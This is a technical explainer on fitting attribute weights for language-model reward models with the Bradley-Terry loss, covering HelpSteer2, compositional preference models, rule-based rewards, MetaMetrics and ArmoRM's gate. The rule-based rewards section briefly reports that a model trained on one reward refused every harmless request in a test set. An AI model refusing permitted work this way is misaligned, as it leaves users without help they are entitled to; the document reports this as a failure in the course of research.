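# Bradley-Terry preference modelling for combining several attribute scores into one reward

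## Pairwise preferences, reward models and attribute scores

Bradley-Terry preference modelling is a statistical method that turns choices between pairs of items into a numerical score for each item. Developers of large language models use it to build reward models, which score the quality of a response. They use these scores to train the language model or to pick among its outputs. Some reward models score each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. Developers must then combine the attribute scores into one reward, and they often choose the weights by fitting them to human choices, again with the Bradley-Terry model. The fit sometimes gives an attribute little or no weight, which may or may not be correct.

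### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to rank the players in a tournament. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. Scores that can take any value, positive or negative, are easier to work with, so most authors write $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the logistic form:

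$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The logistic curve follows from an assumption about how annotators err, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a private bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick a given response is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a similar model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Disagreement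 among annotators therefore sets the unit of the scores, so noisier choices produce a smaller fitted gap for the same difference in quality.

A preference label is the record of which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. To fit scores to many such labels, statisticians use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

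$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. If the chosen response trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore affect the fit much more than pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin.

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the labels don't determine the level of either score. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same quantity $c(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Two reward models that differ by such a shift fit every label equally well. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, a response scoring 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response scoring 2 on another.

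### Reward models and their uses

In a sports league, the Bradley-Terry model has one score per team and many matches per team. Language model leaderboards are similar, and Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But in reward modelling, a given response usually appears in only one comparison, and the responses that matter most, those the language model will write later, appear in none. The score therefore has to be a function of the response's features. Springall used a version of this approach in 1973, making the score a weighted sum of measured features. Fitting then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features.

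The backbone of a modern reward model is a language model with its usual output layer removed. It converts the prompt and response into a vector of numbers, the features, normally taken at the last token (the last word or word fragment of the text). A head, in most cases a single linear layer, turns that vector into a score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this design, trained on the loss above, as the standard one.

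The labels come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Human labels need some cleaning. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) sent each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who chose among six options ranging from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. The researchers dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, then the 22% of samples whose rounded average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.878 for the final set. This filtering leaves the reward model's training data with too few close calls, where people weigh one quality against another and reach different conclusions.

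Lambert outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Zhao explains that the penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those the annotators compared. Best-of-N selection is a simpler method that leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A shift $c(x)$ does no harm in best-of-N selection because all N responses answer the same prompt, but it can in reinforcement learning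 because the algorithm learns from rewards on many prompts at once.

Researchers commonly compare reward models on RewardBench, a 2024 test set of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better response higher, so guessing earns about 50%. The tasks fall into four categories:

| Category | What the reward model must tell apart |
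|---|---|
| Chat | a good response from a bad one |
| Chat-Hard | a great response from a good one |
| Safety | a refusal from compliance, when the request is unsafe |
| Reasoning | correct from incorrect answers in maths and coding |

The overall RewardBench score is the mean of the four group scores. Some authors add a fifth group of older test sets at half weight, so published figures for the same model can differ by a point or two. By October 2024 the leading entry had reached 94.1, which leaves little room to separate good reward models. RewardBench also measures only the order of the two responses, so two quite different sets of attribute weights get the same score if they order the same pairs correctly.

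### Why developers score attributes separately

A single reward number doesn't show why a response scored well. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of a high score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who can see that split can recognise a bias toward long answers and correct it by removing length from the total, so separate scores make the reward easier to interpret and control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a single score doesn't show that a response is safe but unhelpful. The remedies it lists include separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

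A reward model trained only on overall preferences can also learn the wrong feature. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in mathematics, where checking an answer takes reasoning and a reward model may learn to score how detailed a solution is instead of whether it is correct. A head trained on correctness ratings is trained on the right target, but it can still learn the same shortcut.

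Converting ratings to preference labels discards the size of the difference between two responses. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues observe, a pair rated 1 and 5 out of 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also lose information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-step scale is too coarse to record such differences, so ratings and preference labels are better treated as complements.

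Heads learn from ratings by regression, which needs no pairs. For each response the annotators supply a list of ratings $a$, one per attribute. The backbone turns the prompt and response into a vector $f(x, y)$, a matrix $W$ holds one column per head, and training minimises the average squared error

$$\lVert W^\top f(x, y) - a \rVert^2.$$

The HelpSteer2 dataset has ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three annotators per response. Its creators trained a backbone with five heads on these ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM by freezing the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitting heads for 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets. With the backbone frozen, fitting the heads is linear regression, which they ran on a CPU. Because such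 heads are trained to predict ratings rather than differences between two responses' scores, their scores have a fixed level and can be compared across prompts.

The heads are not equally reliable, because some learn from much noisier ratings than others. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Scoring attributes separately also does not reliably improve the overall ranking. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model with only a helpfulness head scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while a model with all five heads scored 92.4 and did better only on Chat-Hard. The gap is small, but it suggests that separate heads are useful more for interpretability and control than for accuracy.

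### Many scores, one reward

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both need one number per response. The usual solution is a weighted sum. If head $k$ gives the score $s_k(x, y)$ and has weight $w_k$, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y).$$

For a pair of responses, $d_k$ is the chosen response's score on head $k$ minus the rejected one's. The gap in reward is the margin $m = \sum_k w_k d_k$, and the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(m)$. This is Springall's regression with head scores in place of measured features. Developers can set the weights by hand, fit them to preference labels, or let them vary with the prompt. They can also skip the weights and ask an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses, for an overall verdict.

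In HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues set the weights by hand, using 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence as the reward for training language models. They picked the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench cannot serve as an independent test of them. Complexity and verbosity got no weight, which looks defensible because their correlations with helpfulness across the dataset were only 0.18 and 0.06, respectively.

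A head's weight depends on the units of its scores, so on its own it is a poor measure of how much the attribute matters. Dividing a head's scores by ten and multiplying its weight by ten leaves the reward unchanged. A more useful measure is influence, which is the head's weight multiplied by the typical size of its score differences. In HelpSteer2, most responses are coherent, and coherence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness. If we use these standard deviations as a rough stand-in for the size of the score differences, correctness has about 3.5 times the influence of coherence, although its weight is only 1.8 times as large.

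An attribute is under-weighted if it has less influence than some standard requires. One standard in use is the trade-off that annotators actually make, and the other is what the system's designers want. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* assumes the first when it describes the ideal reward as the attributes multiplied by their "true weights".

Suppose that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, and that score differences on the two attributes are typically of the same size. A fit returns weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety. If response A is one point more helpful and response B is three points safer, the annotators' margin in favour of A is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so 38% of them choose A. The fitted margin is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which predicts 67%. The fit under-weights safety relative to the annotators. This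 statistical error can be reduced with better attribute scores, better data or a better fitting method.

Suppose instead that the fit returns exactly 1 and 0.5, but the company is building a service for teenagers and wants safety to count for 2. The fitted safety weight accurately reflects the annotators' preferences but is lower than the company wants. More labels from the same annotators will only confirm the 0.5. Because the company and its annotators disagree about how much safety should count, the company has to give them different instructions, recruit different people, or set the weight itself.

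Held-out preference labels from the same annotators can help to tell these cases apart. If raising the weight on safety lowers the loss on those labels, the fit had given safety too little weight by the annotators' own standard. If the loss rises and the designers still want the higher weight, they disagree with the annotators about aims. The check only works when the pairs make it possible to separate the attributes' effects. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, where the annotator prefers the cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. That label alone doesn't show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity. Only many pairs, with caution and brevity opposed in different proportions, would show the rate at which annotators trade one for the other.

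## Fitting one fixed set of weights

The simplest way to estimate annotators' trade-offs is to keep the heads frozen and fit one weight per attribute, the same for every prompt. The developer runs the heads once over all the labelled pairs and stores the score differences, then fits the weights without using the backbone or the response text again. Twenty thousand pairs scored on 14 attributes give 280,000 differences, and a laptop can fit the weights to them in seconds.

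### Logistic regression on score differences

Let $d_{nk}$ be the score difference of head $k$ on pair $n$, chosen minus rejected. The margin of the pair is $m_n = \sum_k w_k d_{nk}$. Because $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, the Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs is

$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-m_n}\right).$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are the score differences, and the outcome is whether the annotator chose the first response of the pair.

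Ordinary logistic regression also has an intercept, a constant added to the weighted sum. It has to be left out of this fit because it would favour whichever response comes first in the subtraction, whatever the scores. If every pair is written as chosen minus rejected, a large enough intercept predicts every label correctly while all the weights stay at zero. Some software requires both outcomes in the data, so the developer can swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs. A swap reverses the sign of the differences and changes the outcome from yes to no, but the loss stays the same because $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$.

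Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels when one response's scores are subtracted from the other's, so it can't be given a weight. It can affect the trade-off between attributes only if the weights vary with the prompt.

To find the best weights we need the gradient. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and raising $w_k$ by one unit raises $m_n$ by $d_{nk}$. By the chain rule,

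$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_n \big(1 - \sigma(m_n)\big)\, d_{nk}.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m_n)$ is the predicted probability that the annotator would choose the response they rejected. A pair correctly predicted with 95% confidence therefore contributes only 0.05 of its score difference to the gradient, while a badly mispredicted pair contributes almost all of it. Gradient descent raises a weight when its head scores the chosen response higher on the pairs that the current weights predict poorly.

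Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_j\, \partial w_k} = \sum_n \sigma(m_n)\big(1-\sigma(m_n)\big)\, d_{nj}\, d_{nk}.$$

Along any direction $v$ in the space of weights, the curvature of the loss is $\sum_n \sigma(m_n)(1-\sigma(m_n))\left(\sum_k v_k d_{nk}\right)^2$. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never negative and the loss is convex. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum. If a converged fit gives safety a weight near zero, the cause is the labels, the attribute scores or a penalty the developer added, not the starting point.

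### One step by hand

Suppose that we have four pairs and two heads, helpfulness and safety.

| Pair | Helpfulness difference | Safety difference | Margin after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.13 |

With both weights at zero, every margin is zero and every predicted probability is 0.5. The helpfulness differences add up to 0.8 and the safety differences to 0.6, so the gradient is −0.4 for helpfulness and −0.3 for safety. A step of size 1 moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.3. All four margins are now positive, so the weights rank every pair correctly, and the total loss has fallen from 2.77 to 2.53.

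Doubling both weights would double every margin and lower the loss on every pair, however large the weights already were. The weights therefore grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. Statisticians call such data separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. The size of the weights then depends mostly on how long the developer ran the fit, and only their direction, the ratio of one weight to another, is informative. Size doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty for moving away from the starting model by ten.

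Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction does converge. Gradient descent approaches the direction that, among weights of the same length, makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Once the margins are large, $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-m}$, so the pairs with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient. In our example those are pairs 2 and 3, and the ratio of helpfulness to safety tends to 5:3, compared with 4:3 after the first step. The direction converges very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues also note that the result is specific to plain gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, a common choice for training neural networks, can lead to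 a different direction.

So fitting the same four labels can make a point of safety worth 0.75 points of helpfulness or 0.6, depending on when the fit stops. Any safety weight between one-sixth and four times the helpfulness weight ranks all four pairs correctly. Pair 3 sets the lower limit and pair 4 the upper one, because these are the only pairs in which one response scores higher on helpfulness and the other scores higher on safety.

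Contradictory labels prevent infinite weights. Suppose a second annotator picks the other response in pair 2, which adds a fifth row with differences of −0.2 and −0.1. No weights can rank all five rows correctly, and the loss is now lowest at weights of about 4.8 and 4.0. A large set of human labels nearly always contains such contradictions. Separable data are more likely when the sample is small, especially if it has fewer pairs than attributes, or when a fixed rule produced the labels. As a precaution, developers usually use regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. This keeps the weights finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty strength the developers choose.

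### What a weight means

The weights set the rate of exchange between attributes. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, an extra point of helpfulness multiplies the odds that annotators choose a response by $e^{1}$, about 2.7, and an extra point of safety multiplies them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6. Two points of safety therefore make up exactly for one point of helpfulness. If annotators became more careless by the same amount on all pairs, both weights would shrink by the same factor and the rate of exchange would stay at two to one.

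Economists use the same mathematics under the name conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s to study choices among goods with several attributes. If option $i$ has attribute values $z_{ik}$, the probability of choosing it from a set of options is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\sum_k w_k z_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{\sum_k w_k z_{jk}}}.$$

With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. With more than two, it can be used to fit weights when annotators pick the best of, say, four responses. In a typical application to travel, if commuters' choices between bus and train yield a weight of −0.5 per dollar of fare and −0.1 per minute of travel time, a minute saved is worth 20 cents to them. Unlike a dollar or a minute, a point on a safety head has no fixed meaning. The ratio of two heads' weights is therefore only as meaningful as the scales they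 score on, and retraining either head can change it even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

### Weights fitted to a preference dataset

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, applied this regression almost exactly as described above. Instead of using trained heads, they prompted a language model to score each response on 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, relevance, repetitiveness and whether the response has enough detail. They added response length as a fourteenth. They did this once with GPT-3.5 and once with Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model with 3 billion parameters. The preference labels came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (answers to questions posted online), with 20,000 examples from each. Before fitting, they rescaled every attribute to a mean of 0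 and a variance of 1, which makes the weights roughly comparable as measures of influence. They chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, testing each candidate on portions of the training data left out of the fit.

On HH-RLHF with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the three largest weights went to helpfulness (0.246), enough detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). With Flan-T5-XL, detail and factuality had similar weights (0.244 and 0.227), but the largest weight, 0.420, went to an attribute called "fail-to-consider-context". In the paper's examples, better responses score higher on this attribute, so despite its name, a high score apparently marks a response that does take account of the context, which would explain the positive weight.

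In one of those examples, a user asks what Java programming can create. One response explains that Java is a language for building applications that run on a computer, and the other is just the word "Robots". The first scores higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail and 2.26 on factuality. Multiplied by the GPT-3.5 weights, these differences contribute 0.17, 0.23 and 0.42 to the margin. Factuality has the smallest weight but contributes the most because the two responses differ most on it. The total margin is 0.83, which corresponds to a 70% chance that annotators prefer the first response.

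Having so few weights protects the fit against noise in the data. Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 examples, used one of the two to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and checked whether the other gave similar scores. The scores from two fitted-weight models stayed much closer together than those from two conventional reward models, each made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL to output a single score. Agreement between the fitted-weight models was already stable with a little over 500 examples. In another test, an existing reward model supplied all the labels. As the researchers selected more strongly for the fitted score, the labelling model's score kept rising with it for longer than when they selected for a conventional reward model's score.

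The evidence that the chosen responses are better is weaker. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, then compared that pick with one drawn at random from the same 16. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the picks of the fitted-weight model based on Flan-T5-XL won 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the conventional reward model. On SHP the figures were 58% and 56%, with standard errors of about four points, so there is no clear difference. The fitted-weight model also differs from the conventional one in working from 14 ready-made attribute scores, so the experiment supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the weights.

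### Weights fitted to the designers' rankings

The regression works with any source of preference labels, so designers who disagree with their annotators can write the labels themselves. OpenAI researchers did something close to this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). In one example of the problem they wanted to avoid, some annotators ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Weights fitted to these rankings would have reproduced that preference.

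Their method starts with a written policy on how the language model should handle each type of request. The policy is broken into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", and a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities serve as attribute scores. Five more scores give the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. In total there are 18 to 23 scores, depending on whether the policy calls for compliance, a firm refusal or a gentler one. The reward is

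$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Its weight stays at 1, which fixes the unit for all the others.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy forbids, these might be one perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The policy determines the ranking, so no person has to label the comparisons. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the prompts for the scoring model. Specifying the quality of each response also let the researchers choose which comparisons the data would contain. This mattered because their human-labelled data had too few examples of a refusal as a bad response to a harmless request, and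 a model trained on the resulting reward refused every harmless request in the test set.

The loss is not the Bradley-Terry loss but a hinge loss, which for a pair with margin $m$ equals

$$\max(0,\; 1 - m).$$

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss is convex and pushes the better response above the worse one. But once the margin between them reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the fit. Labels that follow a rule are often separable, and under the hinge loss the weights can stop growing once every margin reaches 1. The margins no longer translate into probabilities of human choice, but this matters little here because the labels record what the designers want, not how often people would agree. Mu and colleagues also added a mild penalty on large weights, and found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

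Researchers on the team then judged the trained language models' responses without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of responses with no disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| Reward used in training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
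| With fitted rule weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Much of this result may come from the rules, or from the synthetic examples that the language model also trained on before reinforcement learning. A separate test comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. The researchers replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones for the five classes, spaced evenly from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and also tried weights ten times as large. Both sets generally led to more refusals of harmless requests than the fitted weights did. But the model trained with the larger set was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels, and it refused far fewer harmless requests. Fitting therefore improved usefulness more than safety, and a company that cared mainly about safety might reasonably have kept the hand-set weights.

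### Equal weights and searched weights

The simplest alternative to fitting is to put all attributes on the same scale and weight them equally. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) compared this with two kinds of fit on several tasks. It combined whole scoring methods, including existing reward models, rather than attribute heads, and first converted each score to a range from 0 to 1. It searched directly for the weights that agreed best with human judgments instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. Agreement between two rankings changes only when two items trade places, so it has no useful gradient. The paper therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which tries some weights, measures the agreement, uses the results so far to estimate which other weights look promising, and tries those next. For comparison, it also used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and so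 isn't limited to a weighted sum.

| Task and measure | Equal weights | Weights from Bayesian optimisation | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy in % | 92.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Question answering, correlation with human ratings | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Summarisation, correlation with human ratings | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Translation, correlation with human ratings | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |

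The summarisation row leaves out scoring methods based on large language models, and the translation row covers methods that compare the output with a reference translation. On RewardBench, fitting the weights raised the score by one point, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from the Chat-Hard category, where accuracy rose from 83.1 to 86.2. The Safety category did not improve. On translation, the fitted weights did slightly worse than equal ones. The gain was large in question answering, where some scoring methods were much poorer than others and equal weighting did worse than the best single method. Fitted weights seem to be most useful when some of the scores are unreliable, since equal weights are hard to improve on when all the scores are good.

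Winata and colleagues fitted their weights on other preference data and kept RewardBench for testing, so their one-point gain is a fair measurement. A RewardBench score for the HelpSteer2 weights (0.65, 0.8 and 0.45) would not be, because Wang and colleagues searched for those weights on RewardBench prompts. Any inflation of the score is probably small, because rankings depend only on the ratios between the three weights, which left two ratios to tune on nearly 3,000 tasks. A bigger worry is that the weights reflect the trade-offs in RewardBench's particular mix of chat, safety and reasoning tasks rather than those of the annotators who rated the responses. The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 also have a correlation of 0.94, so quite different splits of the weight between these two would produce almost the same ranking, and the higher weight on correctness (0.8 against 0.65)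 is not evidence that correctness matters more.

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used language models that are now well out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the mathematics of the fit hasn't changed. Some later reward models have no attribute weights. The conventional ones in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) output a single number and are trained with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies the loss on each pair by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. In earlier tests on HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had found that the scaled loss gave much better results on RewardBench than the ordinary one. A developer who still wants separate attributes could use the same scaling when fitting their weights, so that clear preferences count for more than slight ones. The loss would remain convex because the multipliers are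 positive.

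## Letting the prompt set the weights

Fixed weights apply the same trade-off to every prompt, but the trade-offs annotators make depend on the prompt. If a user asks how to build a weapon, annotators may prefer a refusal to a detailed answer. If a user asks for the solution to an equation, annotators mostly care whether the answer is right. In the blog post that introduced ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that safety needs a large weight on prompts likely to draw unsafe responses but is "almost useless" on mathematics questions.

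The safety head's scores vary a little on any set of responses, so a large safety weight on mathematics questions turns irrelevant variation into reward. The weight would do no harm if the head gave all the answers the same score, because the score differences would be zero.

Suppose that in every pair, response A scores one point higher than response B on helpfulness and one point lower on safety. Half of the prompts are dangerous requests, on which 10% of annotators choose A. The other half are mathematics questions, where the safety gap is only noise and 90% choose A. Fixed weights give every pair the same margin because the score differences are the same, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, from predicting 50% for every pair. Weights that depend on the prompt can be 2.2 on safety for the dangerous requests and 2.2 on helpfulness for the mathematics questions, with zero on the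 other attribute. The predictions are then 10% and 90%, and the average loss falls to 0.33.

A gating network, or gate, is a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs the weights. ArmoRM uses one to combine its 19 heads.

### ArmoRM's heads and gate

ArmoRM's frozen backbone comes from an earlier Bradley-Terry reward model built on the open model Llama-3 8B. Four of ArmoRM's five creators helped build that reward model. Wang and colleagues took the ratings for training the heads from public datasets.

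| Source of the ratings | Heads |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | safety |
| Prometheus, Capybara, OpenOrca | one general score each |

The datasets use different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a range from 0 to 1. They kept separate helpfulness heads for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second, following different instructions. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, and the loss skips the missing ones, so each head has its own linear regression. The coding heads were therefore trained only on answers to coding questions, and the safety head only on BeaverTails, but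 every head scores every response.

The gate's input is the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this vector doesn't depend on the response, and the backbone computes it anyway on the way to scoring the response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units each turn the vector into one number $z_k$ per head, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into weights:

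$$g_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The weights can't be negative and they sum to 1, so the reward $R$ is a weighted average of the head scores. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a scaling factor $\beta$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)]\big).$$

Only the gate and $\beta$ change during this stage.

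Without the scaling factor $\beta$, nearly all predicted probabilities would be close to 50%. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, averaged ArmoRM's head scores with equal weights and found that the two responses in a RewardBench pair differed by only 0.02 to 0.10 on average, depending on the type of pair. A gap of 0.05 gives a probability of 51%. Multiplying the gap by 100, the starting value of $\beta$, raises the probability to 99%. The factor multiplies every reward equally, so it doesn't change rankings.

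The gate has about 6.3 million parameters, compared with 19 for a set of fixed weights. Training it took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor because the researchers had stored the backbone's outputs beforehand. Unlike the fixed fit, the gate has a non-convex loss, so the weights can depend on the random starting point. The gate can also fit quirks of the training pairs that 19 fixed weights can't, such as the typical wording of one dataset's prompts.

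Because the gate's input excludes the response, both responses in a pair get the same weights. So the margin is still a weighted sum of score differences, and a language model in training can't raise its reward by writing text that shifts the weights. But the gate also can't adjust the weights for danger that first appears in the response. If a student asks for help balancing a chemical equation and the response adds instructions for making a toxic gas, the safety weight is still the one for a harmless question.

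### The correction for verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most heads' scores were highly correlated with the verbosity head's scores, so wordier responses tended to score higher on nearly everything. A weighted average without negative weights inherits this bias, whatever the gate does. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score before applying the weights:

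$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_k$ to make the correlation between the corrected score and verbosity zero on UltraFeedback. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. With the more familiar Pearson correlation, $\lambda_k$ is simply the original correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. A head that has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and the same spread of scores needs a $\lambda_k$ of 0.6. The corrected reward is

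$$R = \sum_k g_k s_k - \Big(\sum_k g_k \lambda_k\Big) s_{\text{verbosity}},$$

so verbosity can end up with a negative weight even though the softmax can't output one.

This helps when two answers contain the same information and one of them is padded. The uncorrected heads would tend to favour the padded answer, and the subtraction offsets that advantage. But the formula also penalises useful detail. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.6 for correctness. A full proof scores 0.7 on correctness and 0.8 on verbosity, and a proof with missing steps scores 0.6 and 0.5. The correction reverses their order, giving the full proof 0.22 and the incomplete one 0.30. Thorough answers are often both longer and better, and the correction also removes the correlation between verbosity and score that thoroughness creates.

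A zero correlation on UltraFeedback also doesn't guarantee a zero correlation elsewhere. Each head uses the same $\lambda_k$ for all prompts, so its corrected scores could still favour length on open-ended questions and penalise it on mathematics, with the two errors cancelling in the average. The ArmoRM paper doesn't compare results with and without the correction, so it doesn't show how often the correction helped or did damage.

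### How much the gate added

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo prompted as a judge. A reward model more than 40 times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. Newer reward models overtook ArmoRM within months.

The comparison with the Bradley-Terry model doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because ArmoRM also has new heads, more training data and the verbosity correction. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues added a test that isolates it by keeping the same heads and correction but replacing the gate with one fixed set of learned weights.

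| RewardBench category | Original Bradley-Terry model | 19 heads, fixed weights | 19 heads, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

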